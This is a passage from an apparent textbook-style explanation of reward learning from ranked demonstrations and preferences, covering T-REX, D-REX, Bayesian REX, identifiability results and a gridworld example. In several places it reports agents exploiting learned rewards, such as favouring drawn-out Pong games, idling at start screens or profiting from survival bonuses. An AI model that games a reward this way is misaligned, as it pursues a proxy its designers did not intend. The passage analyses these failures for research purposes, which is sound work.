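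Some of these labels are wrong, because a good demonstration can contain bad moments. A → C → D ranks above A → B → A, but if we cut both into single moves and pair the first ones, the label ranks the move into the mud (A → C) above the move onto the path (A → B). Training can still work if good moments are more common in good demonstrations than in bad ones, because the wrong labels then partly cancel out.

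For Atari, the snippet from the better demonstration also had to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. This rule avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the beginning of a good one, and Brown and colleagues found it worked better than random cutting. They suggest it also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. But the network can then fit many labels by rewarding whatever appears late in a game, even if the ranking is uninformative.

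Once the reward is fixed, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise it. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common policy-gradient method, for 50 million frames per Atari game. They mapped each Atari reward to a number between 0 and 1, so the agent received a positive reward at every step. For the robots, they averaged the outputs of five reward networks and added a standard penalty for large forces. Nobody judges the new behaviour during this training, so T-REX lacks the correction that Christiano's judges provided when an agent found a loophole in the reward.

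### Results on robots and games

Most of the demonstrations came from agents that Brown and colleagues had partly trained on the true reward and saved at intervals. They ranked these demonstrations by true score.

T-REX trained three simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, covered a distance of 46.9 after learning from demonstrations that reached at most 12.5, and 143.4 after learning from a set that reached at most 89.9. With its best set of demonstrations, the one-legged Hopper reached 15.8, compared with 8.0 for the best demonstration and 15.9 for training on the true reward. The four-legged Ant reached only 7.3 after learning from 40 demonstrations, the best of which reached 54.6, while training on the true reward reached 182. Ant's learned reward correlated only loosely with its true return.

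The table gives the Atari results with 12 demonstrations per game. In the last two columns, crowd workers supplied the rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
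| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. It also beat two imitation methods in seven games. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

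A higher score doesn't always mean that T-REX inferred the goal. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. The agent still lost on average, but by less than in the best demonstration. In Qbert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, yet the agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

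Brown and colleagues attribute the failure on Hero to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, in which the player must navigate a maze, blow up walls and rescue people. When trained on demonstrations by human novices, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best novice in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several objectives.

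In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) used the method to train a surgical robot in electrocautery, which cuts tissue with heat from an electric current. They generated partly random movements, ranked them with a formula, and compared only movements that began from the same scene. The learned policies did 64 and 45 per cent better than imitation on two simulated tasks. On a real robot cutting beef muscle, five of seven trials succeeded. Since no surgeon ranked the movements, the trials don't test whether people could supply good enough rankings.

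### Wrong rankings

Brown and colleagues tested how many mistakes T-REX could tolerate by randomly swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the Hopper ranking. Performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. These swaps mostly affect demonstrations of similar quality, so the test didn't cover mistakes on easy pairs, which a judge who misunderstood the task could make.

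The crowd workers watched two Atari demonstrations side by side, read a short description of the game's goal, and chose the better demonstration or answered "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. They dropped pairs with no clear majority, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. They report that the resulting labels were 63 to 88 per cent accurate, but the figure for Enduro in their appendix is 58.6 per cent.

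With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy didn't reliably predict performance. T-REX scored slightly higher on Beam Rider with labels that were 63 per cent accurate than with the true ranking, but its Pong score fell from −2 to −13 with labels that were 80 per cent accurate. The rule about start times may have helped in some games, since it gives the network information about progress that doesn't depend on the labels. On Enduro, where Brown and colleagues had to compare whole games instead of snippets, the score fell from 587 to almost zero.

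T-REX can also be trained without a judge by ranking the robot demonstrations in the order the learning agent produced them, on the assumption that the agent was improving. With this ranking, HalfCheetah reached 154.7 on its best set of demonstrations, compared with 143.4 for the true ranking, while Hopper reached 11.2, compared with 15.8. Both still beat the best demonstration. This version needs recordings of someone learning, and the ranking could be wrong if the learner got worse or picked up a bad habit.

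### Rankings made by adding noise

Most collections of demonstrations have neither a ranking nor a record of someone improving. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, create a ranking by making a copy of the demonstrator progressively worse. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), works as follows:

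1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. This is called behavioural cloning.
2. Run the copy with different amounts of noise. At noise level ε, it picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise does what it learned.
3. Rank every trajectory with less noise above every trajectory with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX and train a new policy on it.

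For each Atari game, D-REX cloned a policy from ten unranked demonstrations and ran it 20 times at each of five noise levels from 0.02 to 1. This produced 100 trajectories, ranked by noise level.

The method assumes that more noise means worse performance. Suppose the copy picks the best action with probability β, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. With noise, the probability of a wrong action is then

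$$p_{\varepsilon} = 1 - \beta(1 - \varepsilon)$$

If β is 0.6, the copy errs 40 per cent of the time without noise, 70 per cent at ε = 0.5, and always at ε = 1. This calculation assumes that β is the same in every state and that the states are independent. It also counts wrong actions rather than lost reward, and the two can differ. In Breakout, for example, a copy with no noise could get stuck because it never launched a new ball, so a little noise improved its play. Across the nine tasks in the experiments, however, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

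D-REX can learn the wrong reward even when noise does make performance worse. Suppose the garden demonstrator always drives A → C → D, for a return of 1. Fully random driving has an average return of 0.5, and the return falls steadily between the two, so the assumption holds. But random moves take the robot onto the path more often, so the path appears mainly in low-ranked trajectories. D-REX therefore learns a lower reward for the path than for the mud, and the resulting policy drives A → C → D again. D-REX can remove a demonstrator's occasional slips, but it treats a consistent mistake as part of the goal. A judge who ranked the two routes to the door could correct this mistake.

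D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In HalfCheetah, the return rose from 188 to 973, because the cloned policy moved forward more than its noisy versions did and the new policy moved forward even more. In Hopper, D-REX reached 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, but adversarial imitation reached 2,700. The table shows results for the Atari games, where the demonstrations differ from those used for T-REX. Its last column comes from a control experiment in which the agent received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game.

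| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Qbert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The control matters because the squashed rewards are always positive, which encourages an agent to survive. An agent rewarded only for surviving beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Qbert. It would also have beaten the best of the weaker demonstrations given to T-REX in five of the seven games the two studies share. In these games, doing better than the demonstrator can therefore be weak evidence that an algorithm has learned what the demonstrator wanted.

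The rankings still contributed something. D-REX outscored the survival reward in every game except Pong, and T-REX outscored it in every shared game except Beam Rider. The clearest evidence comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent trained on the survival reward can survive by doing nothing and so scores almost no points.

D-REX agents also sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards, so Brown and colleagues added four recordings of inactivity for each game and ranked them last. They present D-REX as the first method to improve substantially on its demonstrations without extra supervision, but these recordings do add a small amount of it, because a person had to decide that inactivity was bad.

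### When improvement is certain

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which a learned reward must lead to a policy better than the demonstrations. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The learned policy beats the demonstrations' average if

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_{\Phi} + \frac{2\lVert \epsilon \rVert_{\infty}}{1 - \gamma}$$

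J is the true expected return, π\* is the optimal policy, and 𝒟 is the set of demonstrations. The left side is how far the demonstrations' return falls short of the optimal policy's. ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the expected feature counts of the learned policy and those of the optimal policy.

Dividing all the rewards in the garden by 10 keeps the weights small enough and makes the best return 0.3. Suppose every demonstration is A → C → D, with a return of 0.1, so the left side is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Suppose also that the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.02 for any square. With two moves and no discounting, 1/(1 − γ) becomes 2, so the error term is 2 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.08. If the learned policy takes the path nine times out of ten and always reaches the door, its visits to B and C each differ from the best policy's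 by 0.1. The right side is then 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18, which is less than 0.2, so the policy must beat the demonstrations.

If half the demonstrations took the path, their average return would be 0.2 and the left side would fall to 0.1. The theorem would then no longer guarantee improvement, although the learned policy's return of 0.28 would still be higher than the demonstrations' average. Improvement is easiest to guarantee when the demonstrators are poor. In practice, nobody can check the condition in advance, because both sides depend on the true reward. A large reward error in a single state is enough to violate the condition, even if no demonstration visited that state.

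Rankings help by ruling out rewards that would otherwise fit the data. If we know only the best route in the garden, we can infer only that *path* ≥ *mud* and *door* ≥ *start*. If we plot the two differences on a plane, the possible rewards fill a quarter of it. Ranking A → C → D above A → B → A also requires *door* − *start* to be larger than *path* − *mud*, which leaves an eighth of the plane. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking never leaves more possible rewards than the best policy alone, because it includes every comparison with the best policy and adds others.

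They also estimate how quickly the possibilities shrink. If each random comparison rules out half of the remaining rewards, ruling out x per cent takes

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

comparisons. Seven are then enough to rule out 99 per cent. But the proof assumes that comparisons overlap no more than chance would suggest, and in a small problem they overlap a lot. The garden's six comparisons should leave 1/64 of the possible rewards and actually leave 1/8, since two of them imply the other four.

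The formula is easy to misread because it doesn't include the number of features. For a reward with 1,024 weights, like PIRL's, seven comparisons leave at least 1,017 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting any of them. The remaining 1 per cent can therefore contain very different rewards.

### Ranking moments within one demonstration

A single demonstration can also supply a ranking if the demonstrator's situation tends to improve over time. *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* applies this idea to a person searching for a lump with an ultrasound probe. Most images in such a search are poor. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats frequent images as desirable, so it can reward these poor images instead of the ones that show the lump.

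The ultrasound method samples two images from the same demonstration and labels the later one as better. It then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the rewards of the two images. An image can still get a lower reward than an earlier one, because the model allows some labels to be wrong and similar images must have similar rewards. If the probe passes over the lump early, moves off it, and returns to it at the end, the early view gets a high reward because it looks like the final one.

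The researchers tested the method on a grid with a hidden target. When the demonstrators went straight to the target, temporal ranking and maximum entropy did about equally well, with average returns of 9.5 and 9.6. When the demonstrators had to search first, temporal ranking reached 7.4 and maximum entropy 3.3. A method that assumed the reward rose steadily throughout each demonstration reached 2.8, which suggests that allowing for dips in reward is important.

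They then guided a robot arm by hand through ten searches for a lump of putty in a container of gel. In 15 scans with each learned reward, the robot found the lump consistently with temporal ranking but often missed it with maximum entropy. A model trained on human comparisons rated the images 0.254 on average for temporal ranking and 0.119 for maximum entropy. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, because the ten demonstrations gave temporal ranking 50,000 pairs of images to learn from but gave maximum entropy only ten trajectories.

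Time is a useful signal when a demonstration ends in success, but it would provide little information about a robot that runs equally well throughout. In the garden, it would rank the door above both the path and the mud, but it would never rank the path against the mud, because the robot enters either one on its first move.

### Declared shortfalls instead of rankings

A ranking of demonstrators is also hard to produce when each is good at a different part of the task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for an upper limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return. They keep every reward r that is consistent with all the limits:

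$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 so that the limits have a fixed meaning.

On that scale, the garden's rewards are 0.4 for the path, 0.6 for the door, and 0 for the mud and the start, so the best return is 1. One driver always takes the path but goes on to the door only half the time, so their return is 0.3 below the best. Another always reaches the door but takes the path only half the time, so their return is 0.2 below. If we declare that the two drivers fall short by at most 0.3 and 0.2, the door can be worth at most 0.6 more than the start, and the path at most 0.4 more than the mud.

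Many rewards satisfy both limits, including one that values every square equally. Kim and colleagues choose the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline, such as random driving. In the garden, this choice makes both gaps as large as the limits allow and recovers the original reward exactly, although neither driver was optimal. Ranking the two drivers by their average return would show only that the door gap is larger than the path gap, while ranking their individual drives would show more.

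The result depends heavily on the declared limits. If we declare a limit of 0.1 for the driver who sometimes misses the door, the limits rule out the true reward, and avoiding mud appears to matter more than reaching the door. If we declare 0.5 for both drivers, the method can no longer distinguish the true reward from one that ignores the mud.

When the limits are correct, Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close the remaining rewards come to making the best policy optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared shortfall. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but requires that every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit.

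They also prove that ranking can fail on data where their constraints succeed. Their example is a single choice among three actions with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator takes the best action, two others nearly always take the second, and the last takes the third. The ranking method learns from three comparisons, each placing one of the other demonstrators above the last. Two depend almost entirely on the second action's reward, and only one depends on the best action's. Because the rewards must add up to 1, the Bradley-Terry fit assigns all the reward to the second action and none to the best. Under the constraints, the first demonstrator has a declared shortfall of zero, so only rewards that make the best action optimal remain.

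The proof is correct, but it gives the constraints more information than the rankings. The constraints include the fact that the first demonstrator is optimal, while the rankings leave out that this demonstrator beats the two who favour the second action. If we add those two comparisons, the same fit gives the whole reward to the best action. T-REX normally samples from all the pairs in a ranking, so the example shows a risk of incomplete rankings rather than of ranking itself. Incomplete rankings do occur. In each Atari game, the crowd workers could not agree on 7 to 12 of the 66 pairs.

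Kim and colleagues' experiments give stronger evidence for cases where demonstrators have different skills. They built a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum entropy, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. They left out the ranking method, saying that it did worse and needed a strict order that these demonstrators didn't have, but give no figures for it.

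In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score their answers. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent across the different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than giving every answer the same score.

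Someone then has to set a limit on how far each demonstrator is from perfect, in units of an unknown reward. This is harder than saying which of two demonstrators is better, and it brings back the problem of scale that Sugiyama and colleagues tried to avoid. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. They also show how to add comparisons as further constraints, so ranking some of the demonstrators could make up for loose limits.

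Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, require neither rankings nor limits. They assume all the demonstrators mix the same good policy with the same bad one, but in different proportions. Their algorithm trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. It uses the differences between demonstrators to estimate how skilled each one is and how likely each action is to have come from the good policy. Swapping the good and bad policies would explain the same differences, so the algorithm needs at least one answer from an expert to determine which policy is good.

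The algorithm uses the estimated probabilities as the reward for reinforcement learning and keeps refining them as the agent practises. In simulated control tasks where only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's behaviour came from the good policy, the learned policy performed about as well as one trained on the good part alone. It can therefore be much better than any of the demonstrators. But the method still tries to reproduce the best behaviour already mixed into the data, whereas T-REX's HalfCheetah ran further than any demonstration in its training set.

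## What does a ranking reveal about the reward that actions do not?

If we assume only that a demonstrator acts optimally, her actions never rule out the all-zero reward, but a single strict preference does. If a judge prefers A → B → D to A → C → D, the two returns must differ, but the all-zero reward makes them equal.

If the judge makes mistakes, it takes several answers to get strong evidence against the all-zero reward. Each answer has probability one half under that reward, so a single answer is weak evidence against it. If she picks the clean route ten times out of ten, that result has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the all-zero reward, compared with 0.28 under the true reward. Noisy demonstrations provide evidence against the all-zero reward in the same way, so in this respect rankings are an improvement only over perfect demonstrations.

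### Adding the same number to every reward

Suppose we add a number c to the reward for every move. The return of a segment ζ with n moves then becomes

$$G'(\zeta) = G(\zeta) + cn$$

Adding a constant to every reward changes the returns of two segments of equal length by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. If the lengths differ, the comparison can flip. The single move C → D has a return of 2 and A → C → D has a return of 1, so the judge should prefer the shorter segment. If we add 2 to every reward, the returns become 4 and 5, and she should prefer the longer one.

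Christiano's equal-length clips therefore could not be used to determine c. This doesn't matter if every episode lasts equally long, but it does if the agent can affect when the episode ends. Suppose the garden episode continues until the robot reaches the door. A round trip from A to B and back earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by delaying. If we add 0.1 to every reward, each round trip earns 0.2 and the robot goes back and forth forever. If we subtract 0.1, it goes straight to the door. All three rewards fit comparisons of equal-length clips equally well.

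### Moving reward from one step to another

Potential-based shaping adds to each step the potential of the state the agent enters, minus that of the state it leaves. No amount of behaviour in a fixed environment can reveal it. Without discounting, a segment that passes through states s₀ to sₙ has the shaped return

$$G'(\zeta) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G(\zeta) + \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

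Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. With discounting, the last potential is multiplied by γⁿ.

Shaping doesn't affect a choice between actions, because the possible futures all start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Clips can start in different states and stop partway through, so shaping can change how they rank.

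In the earlier example, shaping changed the reward for moving from A to B from 1 to −2 and left the reward for moving from A to C at −1. If we show a judge these two moves as clips, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will prefer the move from A to B with probability 0.88 under the original reward and 0.27 under the shaped one. Repeated comparisons of these clips can therefore distinguish the two rewards, although comparisons of whole trajectories could not.

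Comparing clips with the same start and end still can't reveal shaping. The argument also holds only if the judge adds up the rewards she sees. If she instead judges how good the robot's decisions were, her answers don't reveal shaping, just as a demonstrator's actions don't.

### What unlimited data would determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards could not be told apart even with unlimited data. The analysis covers endless tasks with discounting and assumes that people behave exactly as the model predicts.

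| Unlimited supply of | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy actions | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
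| Noiseless comparisons of segments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale and the shaping that Bradley-Terry comparisons leave open; the full extent is unknown |

If an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, her actions alone rule out the all-zero reward, unless all actions really are equally good. Every action is optimal under that reward, so she would take each of them some of the time.

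The result for segments of any length is strong, but it depends on comparisons that nobody could make in practice. One of these compares a single step with an empty segment, which has a return of zero. If the judge picks the step 73 per cent of the time, the step's reward must be 1. Real clips have a minimum length and are often all the same length, and comparisons between clips of the same length leave the constant c undetermined. Skalse and colleagues list the effect of limits on length as an open question.

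The table also shows that comparisons can distinguish between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose a slippery plank at A drops the robot on the path or in the mud with equal probability, and that the path earns 1 and the mud earns −1. Whether the demonstrator uses the plank depends on the average reward, which is 0. The average would also be 0 if the path earned −5 and the mud earned 5. A judge sees where the robot landed, so she would prefer the path under the first reward and the mud under the second.

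This matters if someone repairs the plank so that it always leads to the path. Skalse and colleagues prove that when transition probabilities change, a reward learned from actions can take any value for the affected actions. The proof applies to every kind of data that can be computed from action values, which does not include comparisons of trajectories. It also requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

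The extra information in a ranking is often unnecessary if the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues find that optimal actions, noisy actions and Bradley-Terry comparisons are each enough to work out the best policy for the environment they came from. Rankings would add nothing useful to unlimited demonstrations from a person who fits the model, in a garden that never changes. They help when the environment may change, or when the demonstrators are worse than the model assumes.

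### Why mistakes are informative

Comparisons by a judge who never makes a mistake are the only kind of data in the table that may not be enough to find the best policy, because they reveal only the order of the returns. Comparisons by a Bradley-Terry judge also reveal the sizes of the gaps between returns, because she makes fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. If she prefers one trajectory to another with probability p, the gap in return is log(p/(1 − p)), so 0.88 means a gap of about 2 and 0.73 means a gap of about 1.

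The order of the trajectories is not enough to determine the best action when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the gate between B and D is locked half the time, and a robot that finds it locked has to go back to A. Turning right then earns 3 or 0, which averages 1.5, while the muddy route always earns 1, so the robot should turn right. Now suppose the path is worth 0 instead of 1. The four trajectories have returns of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the same order as before, but turning right now averages 0.5, so the robot should take the muddy route.

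A perfect judge gives the same ranking in both cases, and the robot cannot tell which route is better. A Bradley-Terry judge picks the clean route to the door over the muddy one 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. Another solution is to ask the perfect judge about gambles, such as whether she prefers the muddy route for certain or an even chance of A → B → D and A → B → A. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between gambles determine the reward except for its scale, the shaping that comparisons of whole trajectories also leave undetermined, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

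Skalse and colleagues stress that how often a judge prefers one trajectory to another reveals the gap in reward between them only if the judge's mistakes have the assumed form. A judge who presses the wrong key on a tenth of all pairs chooses the better trajectory 90 per cent of the time, whatever the gap. In practice, each judge also sees most pairs only once, so an algorithm has to estimate the frequencies by pooling pairs it treats as similar. The sizes of the learned rewards are therefore less trustworthy than their order.

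Rankings don't reveal the overall scale of the reward, even when the judge fits the model perfectly. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each judge a separate reliability and shows that only the product of that reliability and the gap in return affects her answers. Doubling every reward and halving every reliability therefore leaves the predictions the same. The scale doesn't matter if an agent maximises the learned reward alone, but it does if a programmer adds another term to that reward, such as T-REX's penalty for large forces.

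### Where no compared trajectory goes

Comparing whole trajectories in the garden reveals only two differences, *path* − *mud* and *door* − *start*. To find all four rewards, we also need shorter segments and segments of unequal length:

| Comparison | Probability of the first | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → D or A → C → D | 0.88 | *path* − *mud* = 2 |
| A → C → D or A → C → A | 0.95 | *door* − *start* = 3 |
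| B → D or A → B | 0.73 | *door* − *path* = 1 |
| C → D or A → C → D | 0.73 | *mud* = −1 |

The last line gives the reward for the mud, and the others then give rewards of 1 for the path, 2 for the door and −1 for the start. If we leave out any one comparison, infinitely many reward functions fit the remaining three.

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons can determine it only if the differences in features between compared trajectories cover every direction in which the weights could change. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe this as the usual condition. They also let the judge answer that two trajectories are incomparable, which a single reward cannot express, and learn several rewards at once. Under their model, suitable comparisons always determine the sum of these rewards,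 but with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of individual rewards can fit the same answers.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that comparisons among p + 1 suitable trajectories are enough in principle to learn a reward with p features. It adds that real data sets need significantly more comparisons, because researchers usually don't know whether the reward is a weighted sum or which comparisons to ask for.

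The comparisons must also connect all the trajectories. If a judge compares A → B → D only with A → C → D, and A → B → A only with A → C → A, both answers are about the path and the mud. Neither comparison links a trajectory that reaches the door with one that doesn't. The proof in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* therefore requires a chain of comparisons linking any two trajectories.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows what can happen when no comparison links different states. An owner can keep or replace an engine, and the judge compares the two decisions only for engines with the same mileage. The true reward for keeping an engine is 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the reward for replacing it is always −0.5. The comparisons recover the gap between keeping and replacing, which is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But direct preference optimisation,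 a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, implies rewards for keeping of 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage. An owner who planned ahead with these numbers would see no advantage in having a newer engine. Developers train language models on comparisons with the same structure, between two answers to the same prompt.

With a limited amount of data, partial coverage is also expensive. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed set of trajectories, each with one noisy score for its whole return. Apart from logarithmic factors and approximation errors, their algorithm's policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

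$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories, and C measures coverage. For each action in each state, take the ratio of how often the best policy chooses it to how often it appears in the data; C is the largest of these ratios. If one garden trajectory in ten goes right from A, then C is at least 10. If none do, C is infinite and nothing is guaranteed.

Doubling the trajectory length H requires sixteen times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. They also prove that the number of trajectories needed is larger by a factor of H than when the algorithm receives a reward for every step. Their guarantee for pairwise preferences has the same form, with additional constants from the preference model.

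These guarantees assume that the return is a sum. Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed can grow as 2^H if a trajectory has value only when every step succeeds. A judge who rejects a long proof because of one wrong line applies a standard like this.

Reward-learning software returns a number even for parts of the reward that the comparisons don't cover. That number usually comes from regularisation, a preference for small weights that makes the fit unique. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) separates the resulting bias from the error due to having few comparisons. More comparisons of the same features reduce that error but provide no information about features they don't cover.

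Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a related limit for demonstrations, which don't determine the reward for steps that the demonstrator takes with probability zero. But a demonstrator who could have entered the mud and didn't still provides evidence against it. Rankings provide no such evidence if no judge sees a trajectory through the mud.

### Adding up rewards instead of planning

Rankings also need much less computation. The Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir scores a candidate reward r by the probability of the demonstrator's actions, while a preference-based version uses the probability of the judge's answers:

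$$P(\text{actions} \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a)} \frac{e^{Q_r^{*}(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_r^{*}(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

$$P(\text{preferences} \mid r) = \prod_{\tau_i \succ \tau_j} \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)/\sigma}}{e^{R(\tau_i)/\sigma} + e^{R(\tau_j)/\sigma}}$$

The first formula uses the optimal action values Q*, so the algorithm has to solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward. The second uses only the sum of the rewards along existing trajectories, so the algorithm can finish learning the reward before it searches for the best behaviour.

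Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, used this difference to extend Bayesian reward learning to Atari games. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed the method further and called it Bayesian REX. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to compress each game state into 64 numbers. The network learns by ranking demonstrations, as in T-REX, and by tasks that need no judge, such as predicting the next state or how far apart in time two states are.
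2. Freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers.
3. Add up those numbers along each demonstration and store the totals.
4. Propose new weights repeatedly, and accept or reject each proposal according to how well it predicts the preferences.

With 12 demonstrations, the algorithm can compute all the returns for a new proposal with 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Generating 100,000 samples from 66 preferences took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample from ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics processor, so 100,000 samples would take over a century at that rate.

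The five minutes don't include training the network beforehand or training a policy afterwards. The samples capture uncertainty only about the 64 weights. If the frozen network failed to represent something important, none of the 100,000 rewards would account for it.

Brown and colleagues trained policies on the average of the sampled rewards. These policies beat the best demonstration in all five games tested and beat T-REX's published scores in three of them.

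### Bounds on performance

Many plausible rewards can be used together to estimate how badly a policy might do. Brown and colleagues run the policy, total each of its 64 features over the run, and compute its return under every sampled reward. If the model is right, the true return should exceed the fifth percentile of these returns with 95 per cent probability. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 because preferences don't determine the reward's scale.

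The table compares policies saved during training on the true score, a policy that does nothing, and a policy trained on the most probable reward.

| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best saved policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Worst saved policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
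| Breakout | Best saved policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing has the highest average total reward because the game runs for 99,994 steps and each step earns about 0.001. The best saved policy earns about 0.019 per step but lasts only 2,965 steps. Subtracting a constant 0.002 from every reward would lower the best policy's total to about 52 and the idle policy's to about −97. Complete games differ in length, so ranking them provides some information about this constant. But better players also tended to survive longer, so a reward for surviving can explain part of the ranking.

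The lower bound correctly identifies the idle policy in Beam Rider as bad, because the sampled rewards assign different values to an idle step and these differences add up over a long game. The bound works less well in Breakout, where doing nothing has a better bound than the worst saved policy, and the policy with by far the highest true score has the worst bound. That policy hit bricks in the upper layers, which none of the demonstrations had reached, so the rankings could not show whether hitting them was good.

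Brown and colleagues then added one game by each of these two policies to the ranking, placing the high-scoring policy's game above all the original demonstrations and the idle policy's game below them. The bound rose to 289 for the high-scoring policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. The bounds are useful for finding behaviour that the rankings don't cover, but a low bound can result from either bad behaviour or unfamiliar good behaviour.

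### Choices from different sets of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence. In both, a person makes a noisy choice from a set of options 𝒞:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{R(\psi(c))/\sigma}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{R(\psi(c'))/\sigma}}$$

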